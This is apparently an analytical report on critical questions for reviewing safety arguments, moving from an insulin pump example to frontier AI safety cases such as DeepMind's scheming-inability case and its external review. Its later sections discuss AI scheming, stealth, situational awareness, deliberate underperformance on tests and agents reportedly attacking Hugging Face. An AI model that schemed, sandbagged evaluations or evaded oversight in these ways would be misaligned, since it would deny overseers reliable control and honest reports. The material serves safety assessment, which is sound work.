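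Godden and Walton (2007) answer him in *Advances in the Theory of Argumentation Schemes and Critical Questions* with a general test of good arguments. The premises must be acceptable and relevant to the conclusion, and they must give sufficient reason to believe it. A critical question belongs on a scheme's list if it covers a common way for arguments of that type to fail this test. For arguments from expert opinion, the question about the expert's field tests whether a premise is acceptable, and the one about trustworthiness tests whether the premises are sufficient.

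They therefore argue that a bad answer to any of the questions defeats the argument, but good answers to all of them don't guarantee that it is sound, because the list covers only typical failures.

This seems right, but what is typical depends on where the arguments come from. Lying experts are a familiar problem in court, so a question about honesty belongs on a general list. In hazard analysis, honest experts who overlook something are probably a more common problem, so a list for that field would need more questions about how the expert searched for hazards.

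Godden and Walton also think that the evaluation of a presumptive argument can be closed only relative to what people know at the time. To decide when a critic should stop asking questions, they look at who has the burden of proof. Someone who is asked about alternatives may reply that she can think of none and invite the critic to name one. If he can't, her argument stands. That is fair in conversation, but a safety reviewer should still ask how the developer searched for alternatives.

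Lumer (2022), in *An Epistemological Appraisal of Walton's Argument Schemes*, objects to Walton's whole method of building schemes from common arguments. Lumer would start from the purpose of arguing, which he takes to be justified belief, and work out what an argument needs for its conclusion to be true, close to the truth or probably true. He judges Walton's schemes on effectiveness, completeness, efficiency and justification, where completeness means capturing all the good types of argument, not all the questions about one type. He concludes that the schemes are "neither effective nor truly justified".

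His objection matters for lists of questions because nobody can tell whether a list is long enough without knowing what the answers are supposed to establish. The claim that a pump is "plausibly safe" gives a reviewer little help in deciding what to ask. If the claim is that the pump gives a wrong dose less than once in 10,000 doses, the reviewer can work out what must be true for it to hold and turn each condition into a question.

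Others have looked for completeness in the form that all arguments share. Shiyang Yu and Frank Zenker, in *Schemes, Critical Questions, and Complete Argument Evaluation* (2020), start from the pattern "premises; if premises, then conclusion; so conclusion". They propose a general list of questions for it, which they consider arguably complete, as a guide for anyone writing questions for a particular scheme. *TRACE*, the 2026 proposal for auditing decisions by AI agents, similarly claims that a step in an argument can be attacked in exactly three places, because it consists of premises, a rule and a conclusion. This kind of completeness is genuine but easy to achieve. Knowing that any objection to the proof about maxDose must concern a premise, the rule or the conclusion would not lead a reviewer to the alarm routine.

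### A motor controller from another pump

New questions have to come from somewhere, and a new scheme is a good way to compare the sources. Yuan and Kelly mention component reuse as a scheme that somebody could still write. It might run:

- Premise: component C worked safely in system A.
- Premise: system B uses the same component.
- Warrant: a component that worked safely in one system will generally work safely in another that makes similar demands on it.
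- Conclusion: C will work safely in system B.

Suppose the insulin pump's developer takes the motor controller from a hospital pump that delivers painkillers. The quickest way to find questions is to negate each premise and the warrant. Did the controller work safely in the hospital pump? Is the insulin pump's controller the same? Do the two pumps make different demands on it?

Whether a list of critical questions can be complete depends on what each question is for. *Critical Questions in Computational Models of Legal Argument* (Walton and Gordon, 2005) describes four roles that Bart Verheij, a researcher in AI and law, found for critical questions. They can test a premise, set a condition for using the scheme, point to an exception, or point to other arguments about the conclusion. Verheij would leave out questions that only restate a premise, because people should check the premises of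 any argument. But a list can cover all of these questions, since a scheme has a fixed number of premises. The number of exceptions is not fixed. Negating the warrant gives a single question that covers every exception, but it doesn't name any, and a developer can too easily answer that the demands are much the same.

A formal model of the inference makes the questions more precise. Bench-Capon and Atkinson took this approach when they expanded Walton's four questions about practical reasoning to sixteen, hoping for a complete list. They then restated the questions in a model of possible states of the world, where τ(q, j) is the state that results if all the agents together perform the actions j in state q. The question "Will the action have the stated consequences?" becomes "Is τ(q, j) the state that the arguer predicts?" Because j includes everyone's actions, the model also led them to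 a seventeenth question, whether an action might fail because of what somebody else does. They acknowledge that the question about consequences could have covered this, so the number of questions depends partly on how fine-grained the model is.

The same can be done for the motor controller. Let f₁(x) be its output for input x in the hospital pump, and f₂(x) its output in the insulin pump. Let T be the set of inputs in the hospital pump's service record, and I the set of inputs that the insulin pump will supply. Let S₁ and S₂ be the outputs that are safe in each pump. The argument then needs four conditions:

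1. The record is good: f₁(x) is in S₁ for every x in T.
2. The component is the same: f₂(x) = f₁(x) for every x.
3. The record covers the new use: every member of I is in T.
4. The standard of safety is no stricter: every member of S₁ is in S₂.

Any input that the insulin pump will supply is in the record (condition 3), so the old controller's output for it was safe in the hospital pump (condition 1). The new controller gives the same output (condition 2), and that output is safe in the insulin pump (condition 4). Good answers to all four questions therefore guarantee the conclusion, so the list is complete relative to the model.

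In the model, the output depends only on the input, but a real controller may also be affected by temperature, battery voltage or what it did a minute ago. Adding any of these factors to the model leads to another question. Condition 3 is also hard to meet, because no service record includes every possible input. In practice the developer will argue that the new inputs are close enough to the old ones, which makes the argument presumptive again.

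Accident reports are a third source of new questions. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner explained in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993) that some of its software came from an older machine, the Therac-20, which had one of the same faults. On the Therac-20, independent protective hardware had stopped the fault from hurting anyone, but the designers of the Therac-25 relied more on software. The accidents suggest asking whether other parts of the old system hid faults in a reused component. The loss of Ariane 5 suggests also asking whether the component has functions that the new system doesn't need and how it responds to errors.

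The three methods together give a list like this:

| Question | Source | Doubt about the motor controller |
|---|---|---|
| Is it the same component, with the same settings? | Negated premise | Did the developer adjust it for smaller doses? |
| Does the record cover the inputs that the new system will supply? | Formal model | Did the hospital pump ever deliver doses as small as these? |
| Is every output that was safe in the old system safe in the new one? | Formal model | An extra 0.1 ml of a dilute painkiller may be harmless, but the same volume of insulin may not |
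| Does its behaviour depend on anything else that has changed? | Extended model | It used to run on mains power and now runs on a battery |
| Did other parts of the old system hide its faults? | Therac-25 | Did nurses notice overdoses in time to stop them? |
| Does it run functions that the new system doesn't need? | Ariane 5 | The hospital pump had a button for extra painkiller. Can anything still trigger that function? |
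| Is its response to an error safe in the new system? | Ariane 5 | It stops and sounds an alarm, but the wearer may be asleep and no nurse is nearby |

The methods overlap. The question from the Therac-25 accident is a more specific version of condition 1, because a record of unharmed patients does not show that the controller's own outputs were safe. A developer with a clean record would probably have said that condition 1 held, but the more specific question is harder to answer without checking. However, accident reports cover only failures that have already happened and been investigated. A developer starting a new list should probably begin with the model, then use accidents to improve the wording and find missing variables.

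### Questions written by language models

Language models can also generate critical questions. In *Critical Questions Generation*, Blanca Calvo Figueras and Rodrigo Agerri compared model-written questions with Walton's, using 21 contributions to political debates in the United States and Britain. They derived 129 questions about 51 arguments from Walton's lists. Two open models, Llama 2 and Zephyr, produced 495 candidate questions about the same contributions.

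Many of the candidates were unusable. Some introduced new topics, criticised claims the speaker did not hold, or would have fitted any argument. Removing the unusable ones left 308 relevant questions. The researchers took those that concerned one of the 51 arguments but had no equivalent on Walton's lists, and asked whether the answer could make the argument less acceptable. In the end, 137 different questions passed, or 28 per cent of the candidates. Because one question can apply to several arguments, they formed 207 valid question-argument pairs.

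Only 52 of the 207 pairs, about a quarter, matched a question from Walton's lists. The lists were clearly not complete, although the models had large gaps too. Those 52 pairs can match at most 52 of the 129 questions derived from Walton, so the models missed at least 60 per cent of them. The two sources also produced different kinds of question:

| What the question asks about | Walton's lists | Language models |
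|---|---|---|
| Relation between premises and conclusion | 27% | 21% |
| Evidence | 24% | 27% |
| Exceptions | 18% | 3% |
| Consequences | 11% | 17% |
| Source | 11% | 3% |
| Alternatives | 5% | 3% |
| Definitions | 0% | 16% |
| Other | 5% | 10% |

The most interesting questions ask for definitions. When a speaker said that a form of capitalism was not generating "sufficient surpluses", one model produced a question about how to define and measure a sufficient surplus. A similar question could expose an ambiguous use of "the dose" in the pump's safety case. The models were much worse at producing questions about exceptions, which often matter most in a safety argument.

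The exact proportions may not carry over to safety review. The texts were debates, the sample was small, and agreement between two annotators on which questions were valid was 0.65 in a trial. The models date from 2023 and are far behind current ones. The proportions also depended on the prompt, and adding a definition of critical questions to it lowered the share of relevant questions from 81 to 71 per cent for Llama 2 and from 68 to 29 per cent for Zephyr.

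In a 2025 competition at a workshop on argument mining, each system had to write three useful critical questions about each debate contribution. The winning team, ELLIS Alicante, used one language model to write a larger set of candidates and another to choose the best. That approach would suit a safety reviewer, who needs a few good questions more than a long list of poor ones. But the scoring covered only whether the three questions were useful, so a system could do very well without raising the most important doubt. To test for completeness, researchers would need to use arguments with known flaws and count the flaws that no question addressed.

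### What a full score can hide

*TRACE* scores arguments against a list of critical questions. Its coverage score is the share of applicable questions that have answers. In its main example, somebody argues that schools should fund music lessons to raise maths scores, because pupils who take music lessons do better at maths. The speaker doesn't address whether family income explains both, whether pupils who are good at maths are more likely to take up music, or whether tutoring would work better. None of the argument's critical questions is answered, so its coverage is zero.

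A low score like this shows which work the arguer has not done. A full score is harder to interpret. An argument from formal verification gets 100 per cent as soon as the developer answers Yuan and Kelly's single question, even if nobody has compared the model with the real pump. If the list for reused components had only the first three questions in the table above, a developer who answered them would also get 100 per cent. Adding the other four would cut the score to 43 per cent, although the argument would be the same.

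A developer can also raise the score by declaring that awkward questions do not apply. A developer who answers four of the seven questions has 57 per cent coverage, but this rises to 100 per cent if the reviewer accepts that the other three are irrelevant. A reviewer should therefore ask for a reason whenever a developer leaves out a question.

The *TRACE* proposal states that its scores measure compliance with a declared policy, not the quality of the reasoning. Each record includes the version of the policy behind it, so a reader can tell which list of questions produced a score, and should not compare scores from different lists. The proposal leaves the main empirical test to future work, so there is no evidence yet that arguments with high coverage are sounder than others.

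A full score with satisfactory answers is an argument from ignorance, which concludes that there is no flaw because the questions revealed none. As with the pump's tests, its strength depends on how likely the questions were to reveal a flaw. Suppose 30 per cent of the inferences in a safety case are flawed. If the list would expose 60 per cent of the flaws, an inference that passes every question still has about a 15 per cent chance of being flawed. If the list would expose 90 per cent, the chance falls to about 4 per cent, but the coverage score is 100 per cent in both cases.

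Reviewers can roughly estimate how many items a list is missing with a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose two reviewers separately write down ways in which an inference could fail. One finds 12, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 12, so if they worked independently, she probably found about half of all the possible failures. That suggests a total of about 20. Together the reviewers have named 16, so about four are still missing.

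The estimate will probably be too low, because some failures are likely to be obvious to everybody and others hard for anyone to see. It will be lower still if both reviewers start from the same list of critical questions, because they will tend to find the same failures. They should therefore write down their own doubts before they look at the list.

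## Which schemes do published safety cases for frontier AI rely on?

Most published safety cases for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) are sketches or templates. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) outlines a case in which the developer names several dangerous capabilities and gives evidence that the model lacks each one, but it does not claim such a case would be sound. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro is a better test for lists of critical questions because it concerns a real model and six outsiders have published a list of the case's weak points.

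### Four types of argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, March 2024) sorts the arguments a developer could use into four types. It does not use Walton's schemes, so the last column below is an interpretation.

| Type | What the developer claims | Closest schemes |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The AI could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | Sign, ignorance |
| Control | The AI could not cause one, given the measures around it | Cause to effect, ignorance |
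| Trustworthiness | The AI could cause one, but it reliably behaves as intended | Sign, analogy between tests and use |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers say that the AI is safe | Expert opinion |

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move down this table as AI systems became more powerful. The types overlap. A control argument makes an inability claim about a more limited setting, namely that neither users nor the AI can get around the restrictions. A deference argument depends on a trustworthiness argument about the advisers, so it leads to the same regress as citing human experts.

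The standard inability argument has six premises, slightly condensed here:

- A red team, whose members play the attacker, has identified strategies by which users or the AI could cause a catastrophe.
- The team has designed proxy tasks, test tasks that stand in for the real ability, so that an AI that fails them could not carry out those strategies.
- The AI fails the tasks even after extra training on them.
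- Such training reliably brings out the ability if the AI has it.
- The AI will go on failing as it learns, or as the developer modifies it, during the period that the safety case covers.
- The red team is good enough at finding strategies, compared with real users and with the AI.

Clymer and colleagues turned three critical questions into the last three premises, as Wyner and Lumer recommend. The questions are whether the search would have found the ability, whether the result will last and whether the list of strategies is complete. A developer who follows this form has to address each one, although stating the premises is easier than supporting them. Clymer and colleagues expect the last premise to be hard to justify, because no red team will think of every strategy.

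### A template for cyberattacks

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies the inability argument to cyberattacks. It breaks down the claim that the AI poses no unacceptable cyber risk into risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a type of attack and a target. In the paper's example, the AI helps a technically minded non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure at the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier up. The proxy tasks are exercises in which players break into a practice system. The results must show that the AI does not raise the non-expert to the apprentice's level.

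Most steps are decompositions or substitutions, two of the CAE building blocks. One substitution replaces the claim that the AI is bad at finding weaknesses with the claim that it fails a set of tests. This is an argument from sign. The template attaches a side-claim, which serves as a side-warrant, that the tests and their conditions resemble the real world. The developer is supposed to support the side-claim with expert opinion or experiments on people.

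The template also calls for testing the "easiest" risk models, on the grounds that an AI that cannot help with the simplest attacks is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This inference assumes that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for AI. Difficulty can differ between people and machines, as with a calculator that multiplies faster than any mathematician but cannot tell the time, so a reviewer should ask for evidence that the tested tasks are also the easiest ones for AI.

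### DeepMind's case, inference by inference

DeepMind's case aims to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developer does not share. As *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* presents it, the core of the argument is:

- Premise: to cause severe harm, a misaligned AI would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, a working knowledge of what it is and where it is running.
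- Premise: the model lacks one or the other.
- Conclusion: the model could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

This argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. DeepMind supports the premises with four presumptive steps. Neither the company nor its reviewers described these steps in Walton's terms, and other readers might choose different labels.

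| Step | Closest scheme | Most awkward critical question |
|---|---|---|
| Experts agree that severe harm requires situational awareness | Expert opinion | What did the experts say that implies this? |
| Oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing severe harm, so an AI would need the same skill | Analogy | Do AI systems and employees differ in ways that weaken the argument? |
| Scores on the proxy tasks indicate real ability | Sign | How strong is the correlation between the two? |
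| The model did badly on the tasks, so it lacks the ability | Ignorance | How complete has the search been? |

The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, a total of about four person-months. They used Assurance 2.0, the strict form of CAE, and read the case separately before discussing it. They set out to show that the model was not safe to deploy, to counter the developer's natural bias toward finding it safe.

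DeepMind cites a 2022 report by Ajeya Cotra and a 2024 paper by Richard Ngo and colleagues as evidence of the expert consensus. The reviewers found that Cotra's report supports the idea that deliberate scheming takes some situational awareness, but does not specify how much. Ngo and colleagues also describe ways AI could go wrong without situational awareness. Neither source establishes the minimum level of situational awareness that DeepMind's premise requires, and two publications are weak evidence of a consensus.

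The analogy with employees has three premises of its own: ordinary oversight has kept employees from doing severe harm, companies will watch AI systems at least as closely, and AI systems resemble people in the ways that matter for oversight. DeepMind labels its support for the first premise "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of assertions.

They offered two counter-examples. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million.

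CrowdStrike's update refutes DeepMind's claim, as worded, that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. It is weaker evidence about scheming, because it was an accident and nobody was hiding their intentions. Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, which they set at $1 billion because DeepMind had not set one. Société Générale, which they mention only in an appendix, is a better example because the French bank lost about €4.9 billion in 2008 after a trader concealed what he was doing. To defend the premise, DeepMind would have to argue that the trader was exceptionally good at concealment.

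The proxy tasks were five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. Nine of the eleven are much the same test of whether the model notices that it cannot finish a job without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. They thought that only two of the stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim, and that two others counted slightly against it.

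Inferring inability from poor results has the same weaknesses as any argument from a negative test result. A model might be aware of its situation and still fail because it gives up too soon or uses its tools badly. Each test also ran in a single session, so it could not detect awareness that builds up through stored memories. DeepMind had not ruled out that the model underperformed on purpose.

Overall, the reviewers found moderate confirmation for the narrow claims that the model does not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tests. They found only weak confirmation that it lacks the abilities in real use, which is what matters in deployment. They gave no likelihood ratios because the figures would have been too subjective and the tests overlapped. The two people who did this part of the review valued the thinking it required but found its outputs "not directly useful".

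### Three counter-cases and DeepMind's position

The reviewers then built three counter-cases. In each, they argue that DeepMind has not justified its claim that the model can't do severe harm, not that the model will do such harm.

The first counter-case is against the use of test results. Its grounds are that particular tests have faults and that black-box testing can never show catastrophic failures to be rare enough, which is similar to Butler and Finelli's argument. The second is against the reliance on human oversight. DeepMind does not say who reviews the model's work, who can stop it or how quickly, and people who oversee machines tend to trust them too much and to tire of alarms.

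According to the third, evidence about the product is not enough without evidence about the organisation. A reviewer would want to know how DeepMind controls changes to the model, how it protects its test software, and who can stop a release despite commercial pressure. Critical questions help little here because they test the inferences in a case, and DeepMind's case contains none about the organisation.

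DeepMind itself listed many of the weaknesses in its safety case, but concluded that the case would hold for the near future, including for immediate successors to the model within four months. It warned readers to take its human comparison scores "with a pinch of salt" and called its pass thresholds "somewhat arbitrary". It has also said that society, not the company, should decide which harms are severe. That is reasonable, but nobody can check a claim about severe harm until someone has decided which harms are severe.

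How harshly to judge the case depends on its purpose. The reviewers judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, but could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to make such a decision or had published it as research. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, while DeepMind's safety framework describes the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory. The case does well as a research paper, and the reviewers praised its clear structure and DeepMind's decision to release the tests. They also said that the case's gaps reflect the state of the whole field.

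### Twenty defeaters, and which questions would raise them

An appendix to the review lists 20 defeaters that two reviewers found by working through every element of the argument. It marks ten of them as doubts that DeepMind had already noted. The table below sorts the defeaters by whether a standard question from Walton or from Yuan and Kelly would raise them.

| What the defeaters challenge | Number | Already noted by DeepMind | Question that would raise them |
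|---|---|---|---|
| The expert consensus | 1 | 0 | What did the experts say that implies the claim? |
| The comparison with employees | 6 | 5 | Do the two cases differ? Is the conclusion right for employees? |
| Whether the tasks represent real ability | 3 | 2 | How strong is the correlation? |
| Whether the model's failures are genuine | 2 | 2 | Would something else account for the results? |
| Noisy human scores and an arbitrary threshold | 2 | 1 | Did the testers do it properly? Is the testing statistically significant? |
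| **Raised by a standard question** | **14** | **10** | |
| A top claim broader than the argument | 1 | 0 | None |
| The "or" between stealth and awareness | 2 | 0 | None |
| An unclear system boundary | 3 | 0 | None |
| **Not raised** | **6** | **0** | |

In this example, a reviewer using the lists of standard questions would mostly have rediscovered DeepMind's own doubts. The questions would have raised 14 of the 20 defeaters, including all ten that DeepMind had already identified but only four of the ten that the reviewers added.

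The count is illustrative because it comes from a single case, and because matching a question to a known defeater is easier than using the question to find one. Some entries also overlap, and some could be counted as either matched or missed. Counting the noisy scores and the arbitrary threshold as missed would lower the total to 12.

The total would be higher with a different choice of scheme. "Severe harm requires these abilities; the model lacks one; so there will be no severe harm" has the same form as an argument that a mitigation blocks the only pathway to a hazard. A reviewer who noticed this would ask whether there are other pathways to the harm, and could then find the two defeaters about the "or" and arguably two of those about the system boundary, for a total of up to 18. But that question is not on Walton's lists or Yuan and Kelly's, and a reviewer who had classified the step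 as an argument from expert opinion would not think to ask it.

The defeaters about the system boundary arise because DeepMind mostly tested the model alone. In use, the model has stored memories, tools and instructions that can give it knowledge or access it lacks by itself. The top claim, that the model could not cause severe harm even if misaligned, is too broad because the argument beneath it covers only severe harm through scheming during internal use.

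The "or" is logically sound, because if severe harm requires both abilities, a model that lacks either one can't cause it. The reviewers object that an AI with only one of them might still do severe harm, so they want DeepMind to show that the model lacks both. That would protect the conclusion if one ability turned out to be enough, but it is harder to show. Someone who is 80 per cent sure that the model lacks each ability, and treats the two as independent, can be 96 per cent sure that it lacks at least one but only 64 per cent sure that it lacks both. The 96 per cent is too high if a single cause, such as deliberate underperformance, could spoil both sets of tests.

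### Tests at deployment, or decisions during design

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise the literature on frontier AI safety cases for treating a system as safe because its developer cannot find problems with it at deployment. They point out that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not because planes don't crash in tests. A safety case for AI should therefore also cover earlier decisions, such as what to leave out of the training data or whether to build a model whose written reasoning people cannot follow.

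Feakins and colleagues also question the argument from analogy for using safety cases at all, which is that safety cases should work for AI because they have worked in nuclear power and aviation. In their view, the analogy supports this conclusion only if AI developers also adopt the techniques behind that success, such as systematic hazard analysis and a safety case that engineers keep up to date from the start of development until the system is retired.

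Earlier papers contain partial answers, which deal better with what happens after release than with how the developer built the system. Clymer and colleagues recommend that auditors keep checking whether a safety case holds, and withdraw approval if it doesn't. Goemans and colleagues require the developer to watch for new kinds of attack and to have a written procedure for revising the case. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that other authors mention steps during development, though in little detail.

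A developer could also say that the comparison with aircraft is unfair, because nobody can calculate what a change in training data will do to a model's abilities in the way an engineer can calculate how a thicker blade will change the strength of a turbine. Developers therefore have to rely more on testing. That seems right, but it is a reason to use both kinds of evidence. Suppose a test would detect a dangerous skill 70 per cent of the time, and finds nothing. If there was a 50 per cent chance before the test that the model had the skill, there is still a 23 per cent chance afterwards. If the developer had already cut the chance to 20 per cent by removing most of the relevant training data, the same test result would lower it to 7 per cent.

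They also criticise the notation in the cyber template, where the claim that the AI poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. This omission hides a gap between the evidence and the claim. The evidence is that the developer will watch for new attacks, revise the safety case and respond effectively. That supports the claim that new attacks will not go on for long, but not that there is no risk of them.

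Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators review a "risk case", which argues that a system is dangerous, alongside each safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that the UK's Ministry of Defence considered this idea and rejected it. They are less convincing here, because the counter-cases in the DeepMind review are a modest version of the same idea, and the reviewers found them productive.

### RobotCorp and the second-hand safety case

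In August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried to reuse DeepMind's argument in a new safety case, in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. Stephen Barrett and Robin Bloomfield had also worked on the external review. The team imagined a company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wants an AI coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write its software. The team treated DeepMind's safety case as a supplier's, because engineers who buy a component can often build on its supplier's safety case.

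DeepMind's argument did not fit RobotCorp well, because it covered use inside Google and harm on a scale of perhaps $1 billion, while RobotCorp could accept no deaths and no loss above $10 million. The argument also assumed Google's oversight, which a customer does not receive with the model. Barrett and colleagues therefore suggest that the inability case was really a control case. The motor controller's clean record similarly came from a hospital where nurses caught its errors.

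They kept the inability argument anyway, alongside two others based on physical limits on the robots and checks on the code. Of the 18 defeaters they list, 11 apply to the inability argument. They admit that relying on an argument they describe elsewhere as flawed is somewhat incoherent, and they expect to remove it from any future version.

The reused argument also replaces DeepMind's "or" with "and", in line with the reviewers' advice. The claim is now that the model "does not have both" stealth and situational awareness. Read literally, this still means that the model lacks at least one of them, which is what DeepMind had claimed. To follow the advice, the claim would have to be that the model has neither.

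Barrett and colleagues dealt more successfully with the assumption that oversight works as well on AI systems as on employees. They withdrew it because it specified no quantity and no measurement could count against it. They replaced it with a claim about the proportion of deliberately planted harmful changes that the company's checks would catch. Four of the ten defeaters raised against the oversight argument then no longer applied, because they attacked the idea that a human reviewer can outdo the AI, which the new claim does not assume. However, the evidence for the new claim does not exist yet, so RobotCorp's decision narrowed from whether to deploy the agent to whether to fund more work on the controls.

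The figures in the new case also need work. Its top claim is that the chance of unacceptable harm over three months is below 1 in 10,000. It halves this allowance twice, which leaves 1 in 40,000 for scheming, and then divides scheming into harm through the robots' software and harm through the company's other systems. The case assigns the full 1 in 40,000 to the software, which leaves nothing for the other systems. Experience could not confirm the 1 in 40,000 figure, because showing it with 95 per cent confidence would take about 120,000 harmless three-month periods, or 30,000 years of use.

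Barrett and colleagues think that an inability case that made no assumptions about oversight would be very useful to customers. But they doubt that developers of the most capable systems can keep making such a case, and cite the stealth and situational awareness OpenAI's agents showed when they attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. RobotCorp's move from inability arguments to control arguments follows the order Clymer and colleagues predicted in 2024.

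## Do critical questions help reviewers find weak inferences?

Matching standard critical questions to the known defeaters in Google DeepMind's safety case shows which doubts the questions could have raised, but not what a reviewer using them would have noticed. Finding that out would require an experiment in which two groups of reviewers assess the same flawed safety arguments, only one of them with critical questions. The experimenter would compare how many real flaws each group found, how many sound inferences it wrongly challenged and how long it took.

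Neither Yuan and Kelly nor Greenwell and colleagues seem to have published an experiment testing whether critical questions help reviewers find weak inferences in safety arguments, and possibly nobody has. Most of the evidence therefore comes from related tasks, such as revising essays and inspecting software documents.

### What the experiment would have to measure

Counting only the flaws that reviewers find would be misleading. Suppose a safety case has 100 inferences, 20 of them flawed, and the two groups get these average results (the figures are invented):

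| Result | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Real flaws found | 8 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Sound inferences wrongly challenged | 8 of 80 | 24 of 80 |
| Share of challenges that are right | 50% | 33% |
| Time | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| Real flaws found per hour | 1.3 | 1.2 |

The group with critical questions found four more real flaws than the other group, an increase of 50%, but also raised 16 more false alarms. That trade-off may be acceptable in a safety review. However, the other group might have found just as many flaws if its members had also spent ten hours reviewing.

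A fairer comparison would give everybody the same time and add a third group with no list, told to write down every reason they can think of to doubt each inference. If that group did as well as the one with questions, the benefit would come from the instruction to look for faults, not from the questions.

The person who plants the flaws should not have seen the critical questions, or the flaws may fit them too neatly. Reviewers should get credit for locating a flaw, whatever they call it, because a single bad step can fit the definitions of several fallacies, as Graydon points out in *Formal Assurance Arguments*.

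If reviewers who use the same method typically differ by about 15 percentage points in the share of flaws they find, the experiment would need about 35 reviewers per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points between groups. Finding about a hundred qualified reviewers for the three groups may be the main obstacle.

The length of the safety case would also matter. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) mention in *LLMs as Judges* that a safety case for an air traffic control system can run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. They also describe Kelly's four-stage review process, in which reviewers first work out what the argument is, then check its notation, then check whether it is expressed fully enough, and finally criticise it. Critical questions help mainly with the last stage. A trial on a two-page argument could therefore overstate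 their usefulness to a reviewer who spends most of the time finding the argument.

### Students and software inspectors

The most relevant experiments on critical questions themselves come from education. In *Teaching Critical Questions About Argumentation Through the Revising Process* (2013), Yi Song and Ralph Ferretti taught one group of college students to revise their essays by asking critical questions about arguments from consequences and from example. A second group learned the schemes without the questions, and a third had no instruction. The students who learned the questions wrote better essays than both other groups, with more counterarguments, alternative standpoints and rebuttals.

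The design is useful because its second group separates the effect of the questions from the effect of knowing the schemes. But the students were improving their own essays, and producing more counterarguments does not show that they had found the weakest points.

In *Critical Questions and Argument Stratagems* (2011), Michael Nussbaum and Ordene Edwards describe teaching critical questions to seventh-grade students who were discussing current affairs. Over time, the students made more arguments that weighed the two sides against each other or looked for a practical compromise. That skill would help a hospital board decide whether to issue a pump, but it is less relevant to deciding whether 400 tests support a claim about maxDose.

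Software inspection is more like safety review, because inspectors read a document to find its faults. In *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections* (1995), Adam Porter, Lawrence Votta and Victor Basili had 48 graduate students, in teams of three, inspect requirements documents with known faults. Some students used no particular method, some used a checklist, and others used a "scenario", a procedure for finding one class of fault.

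In one experiment, students who used a checklist found no more faults than students without a method, while teams that used scenarios found roughly 35 per cent more. Attempts to repeat the experiment had mixed results, so the advantage of scenarios is less certain than it first appeared.

Still, the checklist's failure suggests that giving reviewers a list of questions may not help them. A reviewer can answer a generic question such as "Did the testers do it properly?" without looking at anything in particular. "Which leaks did crews have to report?" is closer to a scenario because it specifies what the reviewer has to find out. If the result carries over to safety arguments, dividing the work by scheme might also help, with one reviewer examining every argument from historical data and another every appeal to an expert.

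### A proof about the Desert Bank

Critical questions are one review method that people have recommended without testing. Another is writing safety arguments in formal logic so that a computer can check them. Graydon searched four digital libraries for papers proposing this, selected 20 and found that none gave substantial evidence of a benefit. Six of them claimed or implied that mechanical checking would justify more confidence in an argument's conclusion. In Graydon's view, only John Rushby, a computer scientist who works on formal verification, openly acknowledged that the benefit was a hypothesis that needed experiments.

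Graydon also examines which errors a proof checker could remove. It can find formal fallacies, which are faults in the shape of an argument, such as a conclusion that contradicts a premise. It cannot find faults that depend on what the words mean. He illustrates this with a short program:

- The Desert Bank is a bank.
- Banks are next to rivers.
- Anything that is a bank is next to whatever banks are next to.

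The computer correctly derives that the Desert Bank is next to a river. A person sees at once that "bank" has two meanings, but the program treats the word as a meaningless symbol.

Greenwell and colleagues found seven kinds of error in real safety cases. None is strictly formal, so a proof checker would have been poorly suited to finding them. Critical questions at least target the right kind of error. Graydon worries that formal notation could make an argument so hard to read that people make more mistakes than the checker catches. Critical questions could have a side effect too, since a list might encourage reviewers to stop thinking when they reach the end of it.

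He suggests several experiments that would also suit critical questions, such as timing reviewers, counting the fallacies they miss and testing how well readers understand the argument. He would also measure how much assessors agree on whether evidence is sufficient. If their answers differ widely, some must be wrong, though agreement would not prove them right.

*Computer-assisted safety argument review*, by Yuan, Kelly and Xu, describes a prototype tool that structures the review as a dialogue. Its rules come from a new model that supports both persuasion and requests for information, which they designed after studying five older ones. User evaluations suggested that the approach was useful. But people can like a tool without finding more flaws, so reviewers who use it still need to be compared with reviewers who don't.

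### Eliminative argumentation

An alternative to asking scheme-specific questions is simply to ask what could make the argument wrong. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University built a method around this in *Eliminative Induction* (2013). In eliminative argumentation, as people now call it, confidence in a claim grows as the developer identifies reasons to doubt it and eliminates them. The doubts usually begin with "unless":

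| What the doubt is about | Example for the insulin pump | What would eliminate it |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | No dose exceeds maxDose, unless the motor keeps running after the dose | A separate timer that cuts the motor's power |
| The evidence | All 400 tests gave a correct dose, unless the testers ran an old version | A version number in the test log |
| The inference | The tests show that the limit holds, unless they all used steady blood sugar | More tests with rapid changes |

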